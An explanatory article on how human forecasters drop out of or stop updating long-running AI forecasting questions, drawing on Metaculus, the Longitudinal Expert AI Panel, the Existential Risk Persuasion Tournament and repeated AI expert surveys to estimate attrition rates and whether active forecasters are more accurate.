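# Forecaster attrition and inactive participants on long-running AI questions

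## What does it mean to drop out of a question that stays open for years?

Most published forecasts about artificial intelligence come from groups of people. An organisation asks them when some kind of AI system will exist, or how likely an event is by a given year, and combines their answers into one figure, called the aggregate. Some of these questions stay open for decades, and many early participants stop taking part long before anyone knows the outcome. Survey researchers call this attrition, meaning the lasting departure of people who have answered at least once. Attrition matters because it can change the aggregate even when nobody has learned anything new about AI, or keep it from changing when it should.

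The forecasting website Metaculus has one such question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on which people forecast the date when an AI system with general abilities will first be publicly announced. Around 1,900 people have given a date, and their combined estimate in late 2026 is 15 April 2030. The question opened in August 2020 and, according to an older copy of its page, closes on 24 December 2199 if nobody has built such a system by then.

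One of those 1,900 might be a woman called Ines, who found the question in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, entered a median estimate of 2045, and never logged in again. She may have changed jobs or got bored, or she may still think 2045 and see no reason to enter it again. Metaculus publishes how many people have forecast on the question but not how many still look at it, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the 1,900 are like Ines.

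### Declining, skipping, leaving and going quiet

Ines did answer once. Many people who are invited never do, which is usually called nonresponse at entry. It was common in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that some 280 people, or 7%, completed at least one survey, out of about 4,000 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on the recruitment lists. Respondents differed from invitees in some ways. Twenty-eight percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Correcting for such gaps barely changed the results, but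 the gaps existed before any panellist could drop out.

Skipping a round is different from dropping out. A panel is a fixed group that researchers survey repeatedly, and each round is called a wave. Lugtig (2014), in *Panel Attrition*, objects to classifying panel members as either in or out, because people often miss one or more waves and then come back. Some answer rarely at first and more often later. The article's title lists stayers, fast attriters, gradual attriters and lurkers. This evidence comes from general survey panels, not from forecasters, but the pattern doesn't seem specific to the members of those panels, since a busy professor who forecasts could also miss the April round and answer in May.

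A temporary absence looks the same as a permanent one when it begins. Analysts usually deal with this by comparing two dates. Stayers forecast at both, and leavers forecast only at the first. When LEAP repeated a question from its first wave in its eighth, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported on 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) who had completed both waves. Anyone else from Wave 1 counts as a leaver in that comparison, including a person who was on holiday and rejoined in Wave 9. A count of leavers between two waves will generally overstate attrition because it includes people who later return.

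Some people, like Ines, stay registered but never update. An inactive forecaster is someone who has stopped updating, whether or not the old forecast still counts. Inactivity is hard to interpret because someone who checked the news and found no reason to change their forecast leaves the same record as someone who stopped following the question. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which notes that "Some forecasts stay current and others grow stale", announced a button for forecasters whose view hasn't changed. Pressing it enters the old number again under the current date.

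A forecaster can also withdraw, which removes their forecast from the aggregate from then on. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site by default withdraws a forecast automatically, after a reminder email, once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. On a question that runs for 179 years, that is about 18 years. If the default applies to Ines, her guess from January 2021 stands until around the end of 2038.

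### Four places where people forecast AI

What happens after someone stops depends a good deal on where the forecast was made.

On Metaculus, people can join at any time, choose which questions to answer, and revise their forecasts until a question closes. There are no rounds, so there is no particular day on which Ines failed to take part. New forecasters also keep arriving, so the number of forecasters on a question can rise year after year even though most of the early ones have stopped paying attention.

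LEAP is a paid panel and, according to Murphy and colleagues, the first continuous one made up of AI experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, normally twelve surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which ask for written reasons as well as numbers. Despite the pay, completions fell after the first wave. But the organisers of a paid panel know who is missing each month, along with that person's age, field and employer, which is much more than an outsider can find out about an inactive Metaculus account.

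Closed tournaments have an end date. In the best-known ones, the geopolitical tournaments that produced the original superforecasters, seasons lasted roughly nine months and had over 100 questions, after which the organisers ranked everybody by performance (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Participants knew when the contest would end and could expect a result within the year. Forecasters of general AI can count on neither, which is a reason to be careful when applying retention figures from those tournaments to long AI questions.

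The last setting is the repeated survey, in which researchers put similar questions to a new sample, or to a mixture of new and earlier participants. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed a new sample of authors at two large machine-learning conferences and recontacted all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Of the 352, 84 replied in 2019, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. The new sample gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, close to the 2058 of the whole 2016 survey. Among the 49, the equivalent date moved from 2062 to 2076. That shift was not statistically significant in so small a group, and the new sample was given a slightly different definition, so the contrast is weak evidence. Still, the choice of group could determine whether a reader concluded that AI researchers'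 forecasts had barely changed between 2016 and 2019 or had moved 14 years later.

Some repeated surveys are looser. The AI Digest ran a forecasting survey on AI progress for 2025 and opened another for 2026 to anyone who wanted to take it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 2025 survey.

### Dropped forecasts and kept forecasts

A survey wave includes only the replies to that wave, so a panellist who leaves is missing from every later aggregate. An open platform may keep counting the leaver's last forecast, as Metaculus does, though with less weight as it ages. Most of the difficulties with attrition in AI forecasting come from this difference in how leavers are counted.

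An example in the Metaculus FAQ shows how much arrivals and withdrawals can change an aggregate forecast. Three people forecast the probability of an event over five days. Alex says 80% throughout. Bailey says 60% for three days and then withdraws. Cedar joins on the second day and says 20% from then on. The aggregate is the median, which is the middle forecast when they are ranked, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. It starts at 70%, falls to 60% when Cedar joins, and falls to 50% when Bailey leaves. The mean, which is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, would go from 70% to about 53% and then to 50%. On either measure, the group seems to have become much less confident in the event, although none of the three changed their opinion.

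This is a composition effect, meaning that the aggregate changes only because different people's forecasts go into it. It can happen when forecasters join as easily as when they leave.

Now suppose that Bailey, like Ines, stops forecasting without withdrawing. Leaving aside the discount for older forecasts, the median on the last two days stays at 60%, ten points higher than if Bailey had withdrawn at the same moment. It isn't obvious which figure is better. The 50% comes from two people who both still stand behind their forecasts, while the 60% also includes Bailey, who may or may not still believe 60%.

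If leavers are dropped, the aggregate reflects only the people still active after most of the early forecasters have stopped. If those people think much as the leavers would, the aggregate is only noisier. If they are keener on AI, or more frightened of it, the aggregate drifts towards their view, and to an outside reader the drift looks like a response to news. Keeping leavers avoids this but includes people who are no longer following the question, which does little harm if nothing has happened since they left.

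In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) documented the first problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey of economic predictions whose membership changes over time. They warn that a series of aggregates from such a survey mixes up changes in what individuals expect with changes in who is on the panel. They advise following individual forecasters through time or, failing that, a sub-panel with fixed membership.

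The Forecasting Research Institute's report covers the 264 participants who twice answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale of technological importance. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose further, from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered on both dates, a change in who participated cannot explain the rise. How those who dropped out would have answered in the spring of 2026 is unknown.

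No comparable figure exists for the Metaculus question on general AI. When 1,499 people had forecast on it, the median was early April 2030. By late October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast, and a Metaculus listing showed a median of June 2033. The median is now back in April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. Some of that swing is surely people changing their minds. Some may come from several hundred newcomers who disagreed with the earlier forecasters, or from old forecasts losing weight. The published medians and forecaster counts are not enough to separate these causes.

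### Why long AI questions are exposed

Part of the problem is that the reward comes so late. Ines will get a final score when somebody announces a general AI system, or in 2199. Organisers know this and tend to offer prizes for questions that resolve sooner. In 2022 Metaculus opened a tournament on 30 measures of human progress, including the computing power used to train AI, with forecasts for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. It offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 for the three-year ones. For the three later dates there was no accuracy prize, only $4,000 for good comments. An average of 19 people forecast on each question, on a site with more than 2,000 forecasters. LEAP includes questions that resolve within months in its surveys, partly to find out whether people who do well on those hold different views about the long run. This gives panellists some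 feedback, but not on the questions that stay open.

Forecasts about AI also go out of date quickly. In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about the longest software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Task length is the number of hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record available to panellists who replied in the first week was therefore about half the one available to those who replied in the last three days. A forecast from January 2021 is probably much further out of date.

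An abandoned forecast may also be wrong in a predictable direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress. A forecast that has not been updated since early 2025 is therefore more likely to be too slow than too fast. Old forecasts can still pull an aggregate towards earlier dates, however. The Metaculus median stood at 2033 in October 2025, so someone who had forecast 2030 and never returned would have been pulling it earlier.

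Even a panel that lost nobody would become dated, because the population of AI experts keeps changing. Murphy and colleagues had to reclassify some people by current employer at enrolment, because they had selected them as academic computer scientists but they had since moved to AI companies. New people also enter the field. After ten years, a panel that kept every member would represent the people who counted as experts when it began, and that may not be the group whose opinion anyone wants by then.

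The institute cannot settle every LEAP question with outside data, so for some questions the answer is the panel's own later opinion. For instance, panellists have estimated how their fellow panellists will describe the pace of AI progress in 2030, and whether more than half of them will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The project's planned three years end in 2028, and anyone who polls the panel in 2030 or later will hear only from members who can still be found and are still willing to reply. If those members differ from the ones who have left, attrition will have changed the outcome as well as the forecast.

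## How many forecasters leave, and how quickly?

The number of LEAP members left to poll in 2030 depends on how quickly they leave. LEAP is also the best place to measure attrition in AI forecasting, because it surveys the same people about once a month. The institute has published enough figures from the panel's first year to estimate how many have stayed.

### What LEAP asks of its members

A LEAP survey has five or six forecasting questions, and the institute tells panellists to expect it to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert took 44 minutes. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median superforecaster took 90 minutes and the median member of the public, whom LEAP surveys as a comparison group, took 29. The true times are probably longer, because the timer stops whenever somebody leaves the survey page, even to look something up. The Pew Research Center's general opinion panel,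 the American Trends Panel, aims for surveys of 10 to 15 minutes.

The institute pays panellists for each survey they complete. Experts get about $167 a survey ($2,000 a year), superforecasters about $83 ($1,000 a year) and members of the public $8. At the median completion times, experts earn about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. A panellist who misses a month loses that month's payment and has less chance of winning an accuracy prize, but keeps all earlier earnings.

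### The first three waves

Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey. About 280 came from the institute's recruitment lists, and the rest seem to have joined in other ways, such as through a recommendation from another invitee.

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell 23% between Wave 1 and Wave 2, and 4% between Wave 2 and Wave 3. The 23% figure cannot be right for experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's report on the second survey, gives 277 expert respondents. A 23% fall to 277 would mean that about 360 experts completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed at least one of the three waves.

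Both percentages make sense if they describe the whole panel. Wave 2 had 1,357 participants (277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public). If that was a 23% drop, about 1,760 people completed Wave 1, which is possible because roughly 1,800 people took part in at least one of the three waves.

The 4% fits the same explanation. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues break down the fall in completions from Wave 2 to Wave 3 by group. Applying their percentages to the Wave 2 headcounts gives about 263 experts, 56 superforecasters and 983 members of the public in Wave 3, which would mean completions fell by 5% among experts and 4% across the whole panel.

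The number of experts therefore fell by at most 18% between the first two waves, from 339 to 277. The fall was smaller if some of the 339 joined after Wave 1, which seems likely because the institute allows people to join late. If all 1,400 members of the public who ever took part had completed Wave 1, only about 300 experts could have completed it, and the fall would have been about 8%.

The table gives the same figures by group. The drop from Wave 1 to Wave 2 is an upper bound, because it is calculated as if everyone who took part in any of the three waves had completed Wave 1. The Wave 3 counts are estimates based on the published percentages.

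| Group | Completed any of Waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 (estimated) | Largest possible fall, Wave 1 to 2 | Reported fall, Wave 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 60 | 17% | 4.7% |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 57 | 54 | 25% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 59 | 12% | 1.7% |
| AI policy experts | 119 | 97 | 90 | 18% | 7.2% |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 | 3% | 3.5% |
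| Public | 1,400 | 1,022 | 983 | 27% | 3.8% |

Most of the 23% fall in participants came from the public. Wave 2 had about 400 fewer people than Wave 1, of whom at most 62 were experts and two were superforecasters. The 23% figure is therefore a poor measure of attrition among AI experts.

Among the experts, economists seem to have lost the smallest share of their group, and industry staff may have lost the largest. But the groups are small, and the economists' 1.7% and the policy experts' 7.2% represent only one and seven people. Industry staff were already underrepresented among respondents relative to invitees, so losing 25% of them early would matter more than losing the same share of policy experts. That 25% is an upper bound, though, and the figure would be lower if anyone joined the industry group after Wave 1.

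The institute also removed two experts and 35 members of the public for low effort, meaning they finished in under 15 minutes on average and gave reasons averaging fewer than ten words. These people had not left, and the counts exclude them.

### Completions and people

A fall in completions can understate how many experts left. If 277 experts completed Wave 2, about 263 completed Wave 3, and only 339 completed any of the three waves, between 201 and 263 experts must have completed both Wave 2 and Wave 3. At one extreme, 14 experts stopped after Wave 2 and none joined or came back. At the other, 76 stopped and 62 others joined or came back. Completions fall by 5% in either case, but in the second case more than a quarter of the Wave 2 experts were missing a month later. Changes in who responded could therefore distort a comparison of the two waves' medians much more in the second case.

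The length of a wave also affects the count. The institute dates Wave 1 to June and August 2025, so it seems to have stayed open for most of the summer. Wave 2 ran for four weeks, from 18 August to 15 September. By the following year the surveys were open for about three weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the dates of Wave 9 as 19 May to 10 June 2026. A professor who takes five weeks to answer a survey would have counted as a participant in Wave 1 and as missing from Wave 9, even if they were just as willing to take part. Shorter deadlines may therefore explain some of the early fall.

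### From Wave 3 to Wave 8

The Forecasting Research Institute counted 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8. At most 399 could have completed Wave 1, because only 339 experts and 60 superforecasters completed any of the first three surveys. So at least 66% of those who completed Wave 1 also completed Wave 8, nine months later, though some may have skipped surveys in between.

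The institute did not split the 264 into experts and superforecasters, but the split can be estimated from two of its percentages. In Wave 8, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, and 50.9% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute does not reweight its superforecasters, so each percentage should be a whole number of people divided by the group's size. If the same people answered both questions, the only group size below 106 that produces both figures is 53, with 37 people giving the first answer and 27 the second.

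If 53 of the 264 people who completed Wave 8 were superforecasters, at least 211 were experts. That is 62% of the largest number of experts who could have completed Wave 1, so expert retention over the nine months was at least 62%. The number of superforecasters fell from 58 in Wave 2 to about 56 in Wave 3 and 53 in Wave 8, a loss of about 1% per survey over the last five.

About 319 experts and superforecasters completed Wave 3 and at least 264 completed Wave 8, so the panel shrank by no more than about 17% over five surveys, or just under 4% a survey. The fall was probably smaller, because the 264 excludes anyone who completed Wave 8 but missed Wave 1.

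The institute's monthly posts give less information about participation. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on Wave 4, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on Wave 10, report the median expert's predictions but not the number of experts behind them. Readers therefore can't tell a median from 260 experts from a median from 150.

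### Do losses slow down?

Losses across the whole LEAP panel clearly slowed after the first survey. Completions fell by 23% after the first survey and by 4% after the second. The slowdown was milder among experts, whose completions fell by between 8% and 18% after the first survey and by 5% after the second. The number of experts then went from about 263 in Wave 3 to at least 211 in Wave 8, an average fall of at most 4.3% per survey. Superforecasters show no early spike in departures, but there are only 60 of them, so a handful of departures could change that.

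General household panels tend to show the same early drop. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, lost about 12% of its sample between the first year and the second. After that it lost 2% or 3% a year, and by 1989 about half of the original members had gone. Its members report on their own income and work rather than forecasting AI, but both tasks require people to keep agreeing to fill in a long questionnaire.

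A panel's losses would slow over time even if nobody's commitment changed, because the people most likely to leave tend to go first. Suppose a panel starts with 100 people. Twenty joined out of curiosity, and each has an 80% chance of leaving after any given survey. The other 80 are keen, and each has a 2% chance. After the first survey, the panel can expect to lose 16 of the curious and one or two of the keen, or about 18% of its members. Only four curious people are then left, so the next loss is about 6%, and the one after that is about 3%. Slowing losses therefore don't show that people become more committed after a survey or two, though they may.

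A panel can therefore keep almost all its members every month after the first and still be left with an unusual group. In the example, losses have nearly stopped by the fourth survey, but one of the two kinds of people who joined has almost disappeared. This would affect the forecasts if the curious and the keen expected different things from AI.

Measured attrition depends on which wave a researcher starts from. In the example, the panel loses about a quarter of its members between the first and fourth surveys, but only about 8% between the second and fourth. The institute's comparison of Wave 1 with Wave 8 includes the early losses, so it is a stricter test than a comparison starting from Wave 3 would have been.

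### Leaving a tournament and skipping a question

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On some questions about AI timelines, only 12 to 15 experts gave a forecast.

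Counting the other experts as dropouts would seriously overstate attrition, putting it above 80%, because many of the questions were optional and the experts came from several fields. A specialist in pandemics, for example, could take part until October without ever giving a date for an advanced AI system.

An analyst cannot tell from the number of answers to one question whether experts left the tournament or chose not to answer. If 20 of the 80 experts left before the end, and a quarter of the remaining 60 chose to answer a question about AI timelines, that question would have 15 expert forecasts. It would also have 15 if nobody left and about one in five experts chose to answer. To distinguish these cases, the analyst needs to know how many experts were still forecasting on at least one question at the end of the tournament.

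Fifteen forecasts is a small sample of expert opinion on AI timelines whether the other forecasters have left or only skipped the question, but the remedy depends on which they did. If they have left, the organisers need to find them or replace them. If they are still there, the organisers can ask them to answer, though they may get some poorly informed guesses from people who had good reason to skip.

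LEAP has this problem on a small scale. Several panellists decline to answer questions on which they have inside information, so a panellist can complete a survey without answering the question an analyst cares about. For example, a lab employee who knows the results of an unreleased model would not forecast on that model, even if they took part in every survey.

Some uses of old forecasts don't require participants to stay. The institute later scored the tournament's participants on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It needed only their 2022 forecasts, so it could include people who no longer responded. Staying matters when organisers want to know what the same people think now, which is usually what readers want from a question about general AI.

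### Going back to the same researchers

The other group of AI experts whom researchers have questioned repeatedly is the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Murphy and colleagues found only two surveys besides their own that matched AI experts to their earlier answers. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and a 2022 survey by Stein-Perlman and Grace both matched experts to their 2016 answers.

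Zhang and colleagues received replies from 84 of the 352 people who had answered three years before, or 24%. Only 49 people, or 14% of the original group, had usable answers on both dates. The other 35 were willing to take part again, but the study could not use their replies to track changes of mind.

The 24% return rate is far below LEAP's 66%, but these researchers had never joined a panel. They had answered one survey, and three years later another team sent them a new one. In 2016, Grace and colleagues received answers from 21% of the researchers they contacted, so people who had already answered once were hardly more likely to reply in 2019 than newly contacted researchers had been in 2016. The comparison is rough because the surveys differed, but it suggests that answering one survey makes people very little more likely to answer another. Organisers who want to follow the same experts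 over several years probably need to recruit them for that purpose from the start.

### People who came from geopolitical tournaments

Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Others qualified through strong results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. When the institute set up LEAP, it invited 67 people through Good Judgment Inc., the company that maintains the list of superforecasters. Sixty superforecasters took part in at least one of the first three surveys. If all 60 were among the 67 invited, about 90% accepted, compared with 7% of the experts on the recruitment lists.

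The institute could invite only people who were accurate enough to make the list and were still in touch with the company years later. The thousands of ordinary participants who tried a tournament and gave up could not be among the 67, so the superforecasters' retention rate does not represent that of geopolitical tournaments. Most of the merely curious participants described in the earlier example had already left before LEAP began, which would explain why there was no large drop after the superforecasters' first survey.

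Superforecasters earn half as much per survey as experts and spend twice as long on it, but far fewer of them seem to have stopped. This suggests that money isn't what keeps a panel together. It doesn't mean that the experts would have stayed for less pay, since experienced forecasters and busy lab scientists have different uses for their spare time.

### The figures side by side

| Setting | Starting number | Number later | Interval | Pay | Source |
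|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Wave 1 to Wave 2 | 339 at most | 277 | One survey | $167 a survey | Murphy and colleagues; LEAP |
| LEAP public, Wave 1 to Wave 2 | 1,400 at most | 1,022 | One survey | $8 a survey | Murphy and colleagues; LEAP |
| LEAP superforecasters, Wave 2 to Wave 8 | 58 | 53 (inferred) | Eight months | $83 a survey | LEAP; Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 | 399 at most | 264 | Nine months | $167 or $83 a survey | Murphy and colleagues; Forecasting Research Institute |
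| Machine-learning researchers from the 2016 survey | 352 | 84 | Three years | No reward for accuracy in 2016 | Zhang and colleagues |

The time over which a panel loses members matters as much as the number it loses. A household panel loses 3% of its members in a year, while LEAP could lose that share in a month. Between Wave 3 and Wave 8, the combined loss among LEAP's experts and superforecasters averaged at most just under 4% per survey. At that upper limit, a panel surveyed twelve times a year would lose more than a third of its members annually.

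LEAP's three-year plan would allow for about 36 waves. If the 264 people who completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8 left at that maximum rate, about 90 of them would remain at Wave 36. If they left as slowly as the superforecasters have since Wave 3, nearly 200 would remain. The first year's figures are consistent with either rate.

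## Who stops, why, and are the stayers more accurate?

Losing a third of a panel each year would do little harm if the people who left forecast much like those who stayed. Whether they do depends partly on why they left. People who lost an email address when they changed jobs may differ less from those who stayed than people who left because the questions seemed pointless.

### Why forecasters stop

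People have obvious reasons to stop forecasting on long-running AI questions. Nobody will score their forecasts for years, the surveys take a long time, and open platforms rarely pay for forecasts about distant dates. It is harder to show that these reasons make people leave. The closest thing to first-hand evidence is what a few participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said online afterwards. Their remarks are anecdotes, and none was about the AI questions alone.

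One participant thought "attrition of effort and incentives" helped explain why the superforecasters and the experts failed to converge. By the time the organisers brought the two groups together, people had been forecasting for months, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forum. The same participant thought other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides.

Another participant lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. A single forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, according to an old note the participant found. At that pace, the tournament's 172 questions would have taken 258 hours, although many were optional. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. The team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and the participant thought a team of three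 to five would have been more engaging.

These people described doing less rather than leaving. A count of completed surveys would miss this decline, since a five-minute forecast counts as much as a 90-minute one. The accounts also come from people who still cared enough to discuss the tournament months later, so they probably exclude anyone who left out of boredom.

Results from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition suggest that pay and participation requirements can keep forecasters active. IARPA ran this contest after its first geopolitical tournaments, and research teams tried to combine human and machine forecasts. One team received 1,939 volunteers for the 2018 season, who spent an average of 51 minutes taking psychological tests. Only 559 of them made a forecast, and only 326 made five or more. Those 326 answered an average of 14 of the 188 questions. The following year, the team recruited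 paid workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and required at least five forecasts in each weekly session. The average worker answered 55 of 398 questions. The team changed the pay, the rules and the source of recruits at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

### What predicts dropout in other panels

Household and health surveys have much longer records of who leaves. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, reviews research on panels of older people. It separates members who can't be found, members who can be found but don't respond, and members who refuse. Illness and death explain some of the losses in these panels but should matter much less among AI researchers. Other causes could easily apply to both groups, such as being busy, losing interest, or losing a work email address and phone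 number after changing jobs.

Job changes could be a particular problem for an AI panel. Murphy and colleagues found that some of the academics on their list had moved to AI companies by the time they enrolled. If organisers lose contact with participants who make such moves later, the panel would tend to lose people just as they gain a closer view of new AI systems. This is a guess, but organisers could easily reduce the risk by asking for a personal email address.

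Past participation is one of the best predictors of future participation. In the Health and Retirement Study, an American panel of older adults, members who named someone who could help find them later had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in 2018 than those who named nobody. The gap grew to 25.2 points in 2020 and 28.1 in 2022. Wagner and colleagues point out that the contact details may not have caused the gap, because people who supply them may simply be more committed to the study. The distinction doesn't matter much to an organiser who wants to predict dropout. A LEAP member who skips a survey, or needs three reminders to finish one, is probably at higher risk of leaving.

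The evidence on whether frequent surveys make people drop out is mixed. Some panels with more waves or more frequent interviews have lost more members. But in a recent study that used a phone app, short surveys every two weeks kept response rates higher than full-length surveys every four weeks. Length may therefore reduce participation more than frequency does. LEAP's surveys are both long and frequent, so the institute might keep more experts by splitting each survey in half. The gain could be smaller for forecasters, who may have to catch up on the news each time they answer.

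Low attrition can also take a lot of work. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics loses few members in a typical year, but its staff went from making two or three calls to each member per wave in the 1960s and 1970s to making 17 to 21 by the late 2010s. Organizers of a forecasting panel on AI questions who send a couple of reminder emails shouldn't expect the same retention.

### Are active forecasters more accurate?

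Most of the evidence on forecaster attrition comes from geopolitics and economics. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed four seasons of data from the Good Judgment Project, the team whose tournament produced the original superforecasters, mainly to test whether the reasons people write predict their accuracy. They had to decide how active a person must be to enter the analysis, and some of their results depend on the threshold they chose.

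Accuracy scores are standardised so that zero is the average of everyone who forecast on the same questions, and higher is better. Each person counts once per season. The 3,533 people who wrote at least one explanation of ten words or more averaged 0.06. The 1,770 of them who wrote explanations on at least ten questions averaged 0.13. The less active half must therefore have averaged about zero, so the more active half was only slightly more accurate.

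Requiring a minimum of activity also generally made the group's combined forecasts more accurate. For each question, Karvetski and colleagues calculated the mean and median of the first 30 forecasts, all made within two weeks of the question opening. They did this first with no minimum, then with only people who had at least five scored questions in the previous season and five explained forecasts in the current one. Raising both minimums to ten made less difference.

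The researchers think the improvement occurred because active people tend to be more accurate and because the minimum removed many people with only a few, noisy forecasts. The choice of questions may also have contributed. Each rule requires 30 eligible forecasts on a question, so the three versions of the test may cover different questions, and some sets may be easier than others.

Everyone who meets the minimum of five is a stayer, because meeting it requires forecasting in two consecutive seasons. The people it excludes are newcomers and occasional participants. People who left after the first season made no forecasts in the second, so they don't appear in either version of the aggregate. The result suggests that experienced, active forecasters do better without beginners, but it doesn't show that the people who left were less accurate than those who stayed.

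Whether more active forecasters are more accurate also depends on how activity is measured. Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 people from the same project who had each made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions. Those who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate (a correlation of about 0.3), but those who answered more questions were less accurate (a correlation of -0.25). Perhaps people who answer 150 questions have little time to return to any of them. Someone who forecasts on dozens of questions in a week and then disappears would count as very active by number of questions but inactive by frequency of updates.

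All 515 had returned to at least ten questions. The sample excludes anyone who tried a few questions and left, so these correlations compare people who were already fairly committed.

Among volunteers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their future accuracy better than their track record did, until about 40 questions had resolved. Among paid workers, track record was the better predictor from the start, probably because their weekly quota made everyone about equally active. LEAP pays all its members to finish the same survey, so staying active is likely to reveal less about a person's skill there than on Metaculus, where people forecast only when they feel like it.

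Economic forecasters show a similar link between participation and accuracy. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 25 years of inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey. More than 130 forecasters have taken part, over half of them irregularly. Those who took part in a larger share of quarters tended to make smaller errors, although Johnson and colleagues don't say how strong the relationship is. Skill may not entirely explain it. Inflation is much harder to predict in some years than in others, and a forecaster who answered only in the difficult years would have both a low participation rate and large errors.

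### Talent, practice and fresh news

There are three plausible reasons why active people would make better forecasts. Talented forecasters may enjoy forecasting more and so be less likely to leave. People who stay may improve with practice. Or active people's forecasts may be better only because they are newer.

Why stayers are more accurate matters for an aggregate that includes people like Ines, who forecast general AI on Metaculus in January 2021 and never came back. If talented people are more likely to stay, her forecast was probably worse than average on the day she made it. If practice improves accuracy, she might have become as good as the others by staying. If stayers are more accurate because their forecasts are more recent, nothing was wrong with her forecast in 2021, and she could make an equally good one today by updating it.

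Keeping a forecast up to date can make a big difference to measured accuracy. Suppose two equally skilled people give an event a 50% chance on the day a question opens. Halfway through the question's life, news makes the event 90% likely. One of them updates to 90%, but the other has stopped looking. The event then happens. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. The inactive forecaster scores 0.25 every day. The active one scores 0.25 for the first half and 0.01 for the second, averaging 0.13. The inactive forecaster has almost twice the error, although the two showed the same judgement while both were active.

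The project that supplied the data for Atanasov and Himmelstein's correlation counted a person's last forecast each day until the person changed it, so some of the advantage of frequent updaters must come from having newer information.

Freshness is unlikely to explain all of the frequent updaters' advantage. In a separate test, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by other people on the same question, which removes most of the advantage of forecasting late. They also used only each person's first explained forecast on a question, so later updates could not improve the result. Forecasts by frequent updaters still tended to do better, with correlations of 0.14, 0.09 and 0.05 in three successive seasons. These correlations are small, but luck has a large effect on any single forecast. Even a person's accuracy in the previous season had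 a correlation of only about 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. The European Central Bank's survey also suggests that freshness is not the whole explanation, because it collects new forecasts each quarter and so has no stale ones.

Karvetski and colleagues also report a much higher correlation, 0.52, between updating and a person's accuracy over a whole season. That figure is less useful here because they multiplied each person's average score by the share of questions the person answered, so the accuracy measure partly reflects participation. Someone with an average score of 0.3 would get 0.27 after answering 90% of the questions but 0.06 after answering 20%. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because people who update often also answer more questions.

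Evidence that practice improves accuracy is weaker. PredictionBook was a website where hobbyists recorded forecasts and often judged the outcomes themselves. Of its 1,846 users, 615 made only one forecast. Their average Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The 76 people who made more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. But these heavy users scored 0.153 on their first 50 forecasts and 0.156 on their last 50, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from long practice on the site.

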